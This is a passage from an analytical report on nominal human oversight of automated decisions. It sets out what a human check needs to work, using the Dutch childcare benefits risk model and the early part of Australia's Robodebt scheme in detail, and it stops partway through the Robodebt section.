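# Nominal human review of automated decisions: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the Tempe crash and targeting in Gaza

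## What a human check on an automated decision needs in order to work

Public bodies, companies and armed forces use automated systems to pick out benefit claims for investigation, calculate debts, drive cars and propose targets for attack. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the organisation usually adds a "human in the loop", a person who can check the system's output before or while it takes effect. This reviewer may be a benefits official, an intelligence officer or the safety operator in the driver's seat of a test car.

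Organisations describe human review in much the same words. In a written answer to the British Parliament, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, promised that "a human agent always makes final decisions". Civil Service World, in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, carried the same assurance about a fraud-detection tool: "Real people always make the final call". Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised in a March 2026 video about the military's use of AI against Iran that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that this safeguard is fast becoming the default in American policy on government AI.

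What the reviewer should add depends on the purpose of the check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea of human oversight to several traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise a grave act. A reviewer may also bring context. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, points out that an officer with a narrow tool need not check its workings, only whether the result makes sense given information the officer has and the tool lacks. Some reviewers are there mainly so that somebody answers for the decision, which a person can do without ever correcting an error.

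*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assume people can provide it. A committee of the British Parliament published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human does not make the involvement meaningful.

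### Nominal review, and two habits that produce it

Nominal review is a human check that exists on paper but has little or no power to change the outcome. For example, a manager might have to countersign every expense claim that an accounting program has passed. If four hundred claims arrive on a Friday afternoon without receipts, the manager might sign them all by evening without checking any. It is more useful to ask what the manager could have done in the circumstances (their capacity to intervene) than whether they were careless, because carelessness explains little of what went wrong.

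A reviewer overrides the system when they reject or change its output. For example, a loan officer might lend to an applicant whom the bank's software had marked for refusal. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers override.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without weighing other evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both documented in aviation and in monitoring tasks: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system failed to flag. There is also evidence of the bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so we cannot assume that it affected a particular reviewer.

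Automation complacency is the decline in monitoring that sets in when a system usually works. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and investigators have found that it contributed to the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable tends to make people worse at monitoring it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when a system is reliable. An employer can therefore foresee complacency.

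Complacency and automation bias overlap, but complacency affects whether the reviewer looks at an output at all, while automation bias affects how the reviewer interprets it.

### Information, authority, attention and time

A human check needs four things to work: information beyond the system's own output, authority to depart from that output, attention, and time. This list is a way of sorting the evidence from the episodes below and does not come from a statute or study. Sterz and colleagues instead list causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the overseer's own capability from whether any useful intervention is available at that moment.

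A reviewer who knows only what the system reports can do little except agree with it. Even a reviewer with a full file may not judge it independently. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a defendant's risk score, a number a system assigns to a person or case to rank it for checking or action. A high score makes the judge more likely to notice evidence that fits it. One remedy is to withhold the output until the reviewer has reached a view. Another is to make the reviewer think about the case for a while before seeing the output, though people accept such systems less readily. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a useful test of independence, which is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means. A radiologist with the mammogram and the patient's history meets this test, but a surgeon who sees the edges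 of a tissue only through an augmented-reality overlay does not, and so has little to check the overlay against.

Hiding the risk score from reviewers is also only a partial solution. After investigating the DWP's fraud algorithm for three years, the British campaign group Foxglove reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that human caseworkers review every case without seeing the risk score. The score therefore can't sway them, but they may not know what to look for, and their review would then depend on what else is in the file.

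A reviewer needs the authority to override a decision in practice as well as formal permission to do so. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. A reviewer may also let an error through if they must file a report after each override and doubt that their explanation will satisfy anyone. Gaube and colleagues therefore consider the reviewer's willingness to take a risk and the drawbacks of the delay that intervening would cause. Crick, who advises a British government department on science but writes in a personal capacity, judges that an override gives little assurance if the organisation discourages its use in practice.

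Attention is the need that organisations most easily take for granted, because a person at their post appears to be paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The oversight fails even though the overseer has the controls and a clear view. The NTSB concludes from the research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for its failures. That may be too sweeping, since Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and work suggesting that people who meet deliberate faults in training become better at spotting real ones.

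A shortage of time can make intervention physically impossible, as when a button works for only a split second. More often, it determines whether the reviewer can open the file. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure also makes people defer more to the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which people relied on it less when time was critical. A very short review therefore does not prove that the reviewer deferred to the machine, but it does limit how much evidence the reviewer can have read.

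The time needed for human review also conflicts with the reason for automating. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* describes this conflict for general-purpose AI, which does the analytical work itself. If a program summarises a case file, an officer who wants to verify the summary has to read the file. Meaningful oversight then takes the time, attention and expertise that the tool was supposed to free up, so an organisation that wants the full saving has to relax the check.

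These four needs depend on one another. An extra hour is of little use to a reviewer who has no records to consult, and even a reviewer with full records can do little if their employer has ruled out disagreement. A reviewer could also have all four and still approve errors out of indifference, or because they want what the system proposes. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer's intentions as a separate condition, and these matter most where the decision is to kill.

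### Approving each decision, or watching a system run

"Human in the loop" covers two different jobs. The reviewer either approves each decision before it takes effect or watches a system that runs by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux call the first reviewer a gate and the second a switch. They place the border between the two between levels 5 and 6 of an influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. A reviewer who doesn't respond therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

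Neither approving each case nor monitoring an automated system guarantees a real check. The process may require someone to click "approve" on every case, but Baum and Laux deny that a person who exercises no judgement is overseeing anything. A monitor can be just as powerless. When an automated car brakes in an emergency, the event is over before a human could correct it, so a person can only adjust the settings beforehand. An approver also needs enough information and time for each case, while a monitor's main difficulty is staying alert through long stretches when nothing happens, without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

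A person can oversee a system well without ever intervening, just as a lifeguard can do the job perfectly without rescuing anyone all summer. Baum and Laux argue that when a monitor watches an output and deliberately lets it pass, this counts as oversight if the monitor would have stopped a defective one, even though the watching did not change the output. But a lifeguard who slept through a calm summer would have the same record, so a log without interventions doesn't show whether the monitor would have stopped a defective output. Sometimes this is first tested in an accident.

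### Four episodes and the people who investigated them

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a computer model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those that scored high. Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* traces the proposal to the Department of Human Services. The scheme compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). To do so, it spread a year's income evenly over its fortnights to estimate what someone earned in each, a method called income averaging.

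On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to generate human targets, and intelligence officers signed off on the strikes.

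| Episode | Place of the human | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits affair | Officials examined applications that a model had scored as risky | Parliamentary inquiries and a data regulator |
| Robodebt | Officers largely absent from the calculation of debts | A royal commission with compulsory powers |
| Tempe crash | An operator supervised a moving car and could take over | A federal accident board |
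| Targeting in Gaza | Officers approved targets that software had generated | Journalists relying on anonymous soldiers |

The four cases involve different failures. Robodebt largely removed the human step, so it shows more about what an agency loses when it removes a check than about how a check decays. The Tempe operator supervised a vehicle and did not approve individual decisions. Only the Dutch officials and the officers in Gaza judged people's cases one after another, and their errors differed because a government can at least repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but cannot reverse a death. The Dutch affair mainly shows the need for information, Robodebt the need for authority, Tempe the need for attention and Gaza the need for time.

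The four cases differ in their evidence as well as their events. A royal commission is the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, and the Australian Government's *About Royal Commissions* warns that ignoring a commission's notices without a reasonable excuse is an offence. IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) explains that witnesses must answer even when the answer incriminates them. The commission on Robodebt issued 380 notices and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government that set up the commission had criticised the scheme in opposition, which is a reason to examine how it framed the inquiry. But a retired chief justice led the work, and so many documents and so much testimony are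 hard to dismiss as politics.

The Dutch parliamentary inquiries could examine ministers as well as officials. The data regulator had to establish only whether the tax authority had handled personal data lawfully, so its work is more useful for understanding what went into a score than how an official dealt with the file.

The record of the Tempe crash is unusually exact. The car logged its own data and a camera filmed the operator, so the NTSB can time events to a fraction of a second. But the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and American law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation. They knew the technology and the roads, but they also had an interest in the conclusions.

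The evidence for the Gaza account is weaker. +972 Magazine and its partner outlet Local Call relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The journalists could not compel testimony or demand records, and readers cannot judge how much each officer could have known. Six people's descriptions of what they did and saw cannot establish how common it was across an army. Israeli commanders also maintain that the systems do not act autonomously, so the two sides agree that a human approved the targets. How much that approval involved remains an open question.

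## Dutch benefits officials who checked flagged cases without being told why

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. It covers up to 96% of the bill for a low-income household and about a third for a high-income one, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The benefits office, Toeslagen, which was part of the tax authority during the benefits affair, pays the money in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return some of it. Poorer families receive more, so they have more to repay if the office decides they weren't entitled to it.

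From 2011 on, the government pursued benefit fraud more and more severely. In April 2013 the office started using a risk classification model, a program that scored applications for rent and childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. An official decided by hand whether the applicant had a right to benefit in every case that reached the monitoring team, and the model never made that decision. The human check was therefore formally complete.

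### From the application to the official's desk

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, described the procedure to parliament in a letter of November 2021. Once a month, before paying out, the office drew up a draft decision for each claimant from the latest data on income, household and costs. The model gave each draft a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office selected the highest-scoring applications, as many as its staff could handle that month.

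In a second letter, from December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explained that the office skipped high-scoring applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked, and those with an objection pending. The rest went to officials in a monitoring team, who asked the claimant for documents and then approved, changed or stopped the benefit.

Selection hurt some people before an official had opened the file. New claimants received nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took several months and could put a family in financial trouble. Existing claimants who had asked for more kept receiving the old amount while they waited for the increase. Amnesty describes the immediate effect as a suspension of payments, which fits new claimants better than existing ones. In both cases, the score caused the delay without any human approving it.

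Sources differ on when the office stopped using the model, because it did so in stages. The office last ran the model in November 2019, when it moved the staff to a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Management shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Between those dates, the office still used scores from the final run to pick addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, according to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a finance ministry analysis from April 2022.

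### What went into the score

For childcare benefit, the inputs included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare, the applicant's income, age and benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the applicant had a partner. The Dutch magazine Linda reported that the ministry had confirmed that low income was an input from at least March 2016, with varying thresholds, and that a higher income lowered the score.

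Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) is probably wrong to say that the algorithm disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality.

The office removed this input from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it no longer predicted much. But the model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, according to the office's own documentation, to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Half of the selected childcare claimants had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all claimants was 28 years. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) conceded in April 2022 that the age of the number, too,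 could be linked to nationality.

Staff chose the inputs from experience and supplied thousands of examples of applications that officials had found to be right or wrong. The software compared the two sets. If wrong applications came more often from parents who lived over 10 kilometres from the childcare, for example, it set a threshold at that distance and raised the score of anyone who lived farther away. A small personal contribution, the part of the bill that parents pay themselves, often raised the score a lot. Nobody established in advance whether any of these inputs caused errors. The inputs also strengthened or weakened one another, and the ministry maintains that it cannot isolate the effect of any single one.

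It is still possible to see whom the model picked. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compared the childcare claimants whom officials checked after selection with all childcare claimants, on average over the years from 2015 to 2019:

| | Selected claimants | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
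| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The ministry attributes part of this to demography, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so are most at risk of having to repay a lot. That may explain some of the gap in income, but it explains the gap in nationality less well. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën did not rule out bias.

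### What an official could check

Officials handling a flagged case did not know its score or why the model had selected it. The State Secretary for Finance acknowledged this in the November letter. Amnesty had reported a month earlier that civil servants had no access to details of the information behind a score, and called the model a black box for that reason.

The officials still compared the application with the law, checking whether the parents worked enough hours, whether they had paid their personal contribution, and whether the childcare provider was registered. They could choose whether to ask for a few documents or for full proof over a longer period. A reviewer needs information beyond the system's own output, and a childcare contract or a bank statement provides it.

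The officials did not simply agree with the model. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of what followed selection, counts almost 93,000 selected applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them. They raised it in almost 6,000 cases, according to earlier research by the benefits office that the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) reported. So officials reviewed the applications that the model ranked as most likely to be wrong and left the benefit uncut in roughly a third of them. If we treat those cases as overrides, the override rate was high, but the check still protected people badly.

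Officials who were not told why a case was flagged could not tell whether the selection was fair. If they did not know that a foreign nationality had raised the score, they could not discount it. This kind of discrimination also shows up only across many files. An official with one file would see nothing odd about a single mother on a low income whose papers may or may not be in order. More senior officials could have looked at the whole caseload, but the office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, and hardly considered whom the model was selecting until late 2019. The office had an early warning in 2013, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of nationality as an input. After an explanation from the office, the deputy ombudsman accepted that the rules did not discriminate by design but could do so in practice.

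Officials who weren't told why a case was flagged also didn't know what to look for. A doctor given a patient with no stated complaint and a note reading "high risk" would have to test for everything or guess. Withholding a score can protect a reviewer's independence, but it may not have done so here, because the office registered these cases as "high risk". If officials could see that label, they knew that an application was suspect but not why. In September 2021, the office decided to try out a successor model on 500 rent benefit applications, under which the official would know why a case had been selected and would tell the claimant.

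### Decisions based on missing papers

Much of the manual check depended on whether parents sent the documents officials requested. For its 2024 study, the benefits office had staff review 600 childcare files that the model had selected. Officials had written to parents for information in 448 cases, and in 221 of those they received no reply or an incomplete one. They sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221. By law, the office could stop a benefit only after sending a reminder and waiting for its deadline to pass. In some work processes, the office stopped the benefit at the same time as it sent the reminder.

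The pattern is clearest in the 100 sampled files in which officials stopped the benefit altogether. They had written to 92 of these parents, got no complete answer from 88, and sent reminders to six. Most of these decisions therefore rested on a missing or incomplete reply, which is weak evidence about whether the family was entitled to the money. Some parents had sent their documents, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën admitted that the office sometimes lost evidence or failed to record it properly, and then wrongly cut the benefit. A phone call might have cleared up some of these problems, but officials called the parent or a third party in only 96 of the 600 cases.

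Amnesty reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. In the sample, 441 of the 448 letters did state clearly what information the office needed, but that was the judgment of the office's own staff. Even a clear first letter would not tell parents who had answered it why their answer was not good enough.

Parents who objected had a fair chance of winning. In the same 600 files, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and the office conceded to 46 of them. But the 93,000 selected applications led to only about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals.

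### How the officials' decisions fed back into the model

Each finished check could become a new training example for the model. Suppose an official stopped a single mother's benefit because her papers had not arrived, and the office then entered her application as incorrect, along with her income and family situation. The model would give similar parents higher scores, so officials would check more of them and find more missing papers.

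The feedback could correct an error as well as reinforce it. The office also added randomly chosen applications, and the weight of nationality in the model fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without a Dutch passport.

The tax authority's blacklist of possible fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), made reinforcement more likely. An employee at the benefits office's fraud desk decided by hand which tips to enter in it. When the office built the model in 2013, it used cases from the FSV's predecessor as examples. About half of the people the benefits office entered in the FSV were also put on a separate monitoring list, and the ministry does not know why some were listed and others were not. Every application or change from a person on the monitoring list went to an official for checking, and the results went back into the model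 as training examples.

Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe call this a runaway feedback loop in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. People stayed on the FSV blacklist for 4.8 years on average, and each further check in that time gave officials another chance to find fault. Neither the paper nor the ministry has quantified how far the loop distorted the scores. The blacklist and the model were not automatically linked, and selection by the model seldom led to an entry. Among 1,200 sampled rent and childcare cases selected by the model, the office blacklisted 28 people within a year, compared with 34 among 1,200 cases it had selected in other ways. The tax authority switched the blacklist off in February 2020.

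Officials could also mark a claimant for "deviating treatment", which sent every later change to manual checking, partly to stop people from undoing the outcome of a check. Officials used the mark in 233 of the 600 childcare cases from the model and in 186 of the 600 comparison cases. Their guidelines left it unclear when to use the mark.

### Full repayment for small errors

Officials' limited power to act on what they found mattered even more. Until October 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that a small fault could cost a family the whole benefit. If a year of childcare cost €10,000 and the state reimbursed 96% of it, the parents had to pay the remaining €400. If they paid only €350, the office could treat the application as invalid and reclaim all €9,600. According to Amnesty, a missing signature on the childcare contract was also enough. The rules left little or no room to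 adapt the outcome to a family's situation, so an official who found a €50 shortfall could be right about the facts and still ruin the family. In this report's terms, the official had some of the information needed but lacked the authority to change the outcome.

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The office refused the plan if it thought the debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence. Amnesty, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, reports that the office assumed intent or gross negligence by default when parents it regarded as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Officials used the €3,000 threshold to get through thousands of requests faster. The size of a debt is no evidence of intent, especially when a €50 mistake can produce a debt of €9,600.

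The label went to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applications the model had selected, or about 12%. Applicants with the label did not get a personal plan, so the office took no account of what they could afford, and some fell below the subsistence level. The tax authority could also refuse to take part in an arrangement to settle their debts.

Enbergs and colleagues describe how a checkbox led to the same result. The office ticked a box called "1x1" on certain cases, involving people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, before anyone had assessed them by hand. The box meant only that the case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and believed it meant proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan. Caseworkers had little chance of noticing the mistake, because several divisions entered and updated signals in the central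 database by different standards, and nobody could easily see who had registered, changed or acted on a signal.

### Fraud investigations of whole groups

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. Between 2013 and 2019, a team known as CAF examined tips that a "facilitator", such as a childcare agency, was helping people abuse benefits in an organised way. Staff then searched the records for everyone connected with the facilitator, and the benefits office could decide to check all of them by hand. A parent could be investigated without any sign that their own application was wrong.

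In December 2021 the State Secretary for Finance incorrectly told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 the State Secretary reported that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on to investigators.

The accounting firm PwC then examined how much this had mattered and found only a handful of cases, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported in June 2023. Risk scores helped trigger an investigation after three of the team's quick scans. They were also a stated reason for two further cases, one of which led officials to examine 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. In two more, the scores were among the criteria for a sample, and officials investigated 130 people. PwC could not reconstruct every time staff had shared scores internally, because the office kept no record of this. Even so, staff based the group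 investigations mostly on tips and database searches, without the model.

### What the three inquiries found

In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office's use of nationality in the model until October 2018 had been discriminatory, and also unlawful because less intrusive means were available. It later fined the finance minister for this. The finding concerned how people were selected and did not depend on how the official who then checked the file treated them.

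The parliamentary committee on childcare benefits published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, a month before the cabinet resigned. According to Amnesty's summary, the committee found that parents had no chance of proving their innocence for years. The committee also described pressure on officials pursuing fraud to recover enough money to cover their own costs, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were correct.

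A further parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the inquiry found that the model's technology was inadequate, that nobody had corrected for statistical bias, and that the office had spread unlawfully processed data and scores. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the model was meant to find applications with a high chance of error, but that in practice the office confused error with fraud.

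The inquiry found that statistically relevant risk indicators were missing, whereas the ministry had told parliament that it only ever used inputs with predictive value. Both could be right. The model's training examples came from the office's own decisions, so an input can predict which applications officials will mark as wrong without predicting who has no right to benefit.

### How much of the harm came through the model

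Bouwmeester estimates that the tax authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. Bouwmeester's description of the policy behind this as "based on a risk-detection algorithm" overstates the model's role, since the model did not exist in 2012 and the harsh enforcement had begun the year before. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the affair.

Judging by the ministry's numbers, the model's role also seems to have been limited. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the redress organisation had recognised about 5,500 as victims by early 2024. Some of those 5,500 may have been harmed in another way, such as through a group investigation, but the figure leaves out people who suffered from a delay or a cut and were never recognised as victims.

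The benefits office tried to separate the model's effect from that of the manual check. It compared childcare cases selected by the model with cases selected by a much simpler rule, "high benefit, high risk", which picked out anyone whose benefit exceeded a certain amount. Excluding a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims, the redress organisation had recognised 146 of 500 people in the model group as victims and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The office concluded that there was no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model had selected them.

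This evidence is useful, but it supports a narrower point than it may seem to. The researchers deliberately took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from both groups, so the comparison cannot show whether the model led to more stopped benefits than the simple rule did. They did not examine whether the selection was justified or whether any decision was right, and they left the label of intent or gross negligence out of the comparison. Two outside professors validated the design and the results, but the office was still investigating itself. Even if officials treated both groups equally harshly, some parents may have faced that treatment only because the model picked them.

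The law and the people applying it seem to have caused most of the harm. The full repayment rule turned small errors into large debts, and officials applied it regardless of how a case had reached them. Bouwmeester argues that weak control by parliament and the courts helped cause and prolong the affair. The model selected who was exposed to this treatment, and it directed officials towards poor, single and foreign parents. Better information about the score would have helped officials question the selection, but it would not have allowed them to forgive a missing €50.

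### Redress in 2026

It is still uncertain how many families the affair harmed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least €30,000, according to Amnesty, which put the number of compensated children at about 70,000. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not expressly deny the figure but said it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. It will not reclaim compensation from parents who were wrongly recognised.

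If NRC's sources are right, the counts of recognised victims in the model studies are less reliable too. An overgenerous scheme would have recognised people as victims who had suffered no injustice. Their presence in both of the benefits office's comparison groups could have hidden a real difference between the groups.

The basic assessments are nearly complete, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress letter. The work has moved on to compensation for additional damage. Parents can either tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which then sets an amount, or enter their claims at the ministry's online desk, MijnHerstel. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long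 as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month.

The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), and the responsible minister set up a task force to speed up the work. The target was still under pressure in October, according to a government letter, 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). That month the cabinet also sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support parents can expect from municipalities, and gives parents abroad the same terms for support as those in the Netherlands, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire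 verduidelijken* (2026).

Some affected families also lost their children to foster care. The government had promised to review the files of all the children the authorities removed from their homes, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.

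## Australia's Robodebt scheme, which took officers out of the calculation

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the program that pays Australian benefits. Its officers used to investigate about 20,000 suspicious cases a year by hand. For the financial year 2016–17, the department planned to investigate about 783,000 and to settle most of them without an officer, whereas the Dutch benefits office gave an official every case its model selected. Both figures come from *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies.

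Unlike the Dutch officials, Australian officers knew that a case had reached them because the wages a person had declared to Centrelink were lower than those an employer had reported to the tax office. They also had legal powers to find out which figure was right. Robodebt stopped them from using those powers, first through instructions to staff and only a year later through software.

### How income averaging creates a debt

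Australia's Social Security Act ties a benefit to what the person earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. The tax office normally has only a yearly total from each employer, so Robodebt relied on averaging. It spread each total evenly over the period of employment the employer had reported, and employers could report the whole financial year.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The job then ends, and they claim the benefit for the next 13 fortnights. They correctly report zero income each time and owe nothing.

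If the employer has reported A$26,000 for the whole year, averaging puts A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. For every fortnight on benefit, the calculation then runs:

- Reduction: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425
- Entitlement: A$500 − A$425 = A$75
- Supposed debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × A$425 = A$5,525

The 10% "recovery fee" that the scheme added to many debts would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

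Suppose a second person claimed the benefit during the 13 fortnights of work, hid the wages, and claimed nothing afterwards. This person had no right to any of the money and owes A$6,500. Averaging again produces a debt of A$5,525. The honest and dishonest claimants get the same bill because averaging ignores when they earned the money, which is the only difference between them.

One complaint in Glenn's report resembles the first case. Ms H left her job in November 2010 and then went on benefit, but the tax data showed her working for that employer for the entire financial year. Centrelink billed her A$5,874.53 but eventually reduced the debt to zero. In five other complaints, debts of between A$1,441.64 and A$4,386.09 fell to A$610.07 or less after an officer reassessed them. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a representative sample, and averaging can also work in a recipient's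 favour. But the department could not say how typical these cases were, because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

The government had reason to expect problems. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, argues in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the scheme assumed stable earnings throughout the year for many people whose earnings varied, and that "we have known this for a long time".

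### Before 2015, officers looked for the real figures

From 2004 the department compared recipients' declared wages with what employers had reported to the tax office. This turned up roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and gave compliance officers the top 20,000 or so, because it did not have the resources to investigate the rest by hand.

An officer started by checking the file and contacting the recipient. Many discrepancies had an innocent explanation. Someone might have declared wages from "Maccas" while the tax office had the company's proper name, or the employer might have given the wrong dates. A search or a conversation could clear up either problem. If the gap remained, the officer sent a legal notice demanding payslips. If the payslips did not arrive, the officer used the department's powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the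 employer and entered them into a calculation program. The officer then decided whether there was a debt. Between 2007 and 2010, 17% to 26% of discrepancies led to no debt after the department contacted the person.

Before Robodebt, officers sometimes averaged people's income. The guidelines allowed this only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". They also warned that the result could be wrong for people whose income varied or who had worked for part of the year, and reminded staff that a debt needed evidence. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), notes that recipients had often agreed that the averaged figure matched what they earned. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed, royal commission hears* (2023), an official named Tenille Collins told the commission that the department had averaged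 before Robodebt, but had checked more with employers before it told people about possible debts.

### The manual programme of 2015 kept the officers and dropped the employers

The department tested a cheaper method on about 2,600 recipients in 2015. Only 40% made contact after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures, so at most about one recipient in five offered different ones. Almost 70% of the cases ended in a debt, which averaged A$2,546. Because the department treated silence as grounds for a debt, that rate is weak evidence of how many people had been overpaid.

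In July 2015, the department began applying the method to 100,000 cases. Officers stopped asking employers for payroll records to calculate a debt and stopped sending legal notices. Instead, the department wrote to recipients about the discrepancy, asked them to phone within 21 days, and warned that it would otherwise decide using the tax office's information. If a recipient did not answer, or answered only in part, an officer averaged the yearly figure and calculated the debt by hand.

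So an officer worked on every one of these cases. This was valuable to people who phoned because, as Glenn points out, they all spoke to someone who could listen to an explanation, make a judgement and enter the right data. If someone did not phone, the officer only did the arithmetic.

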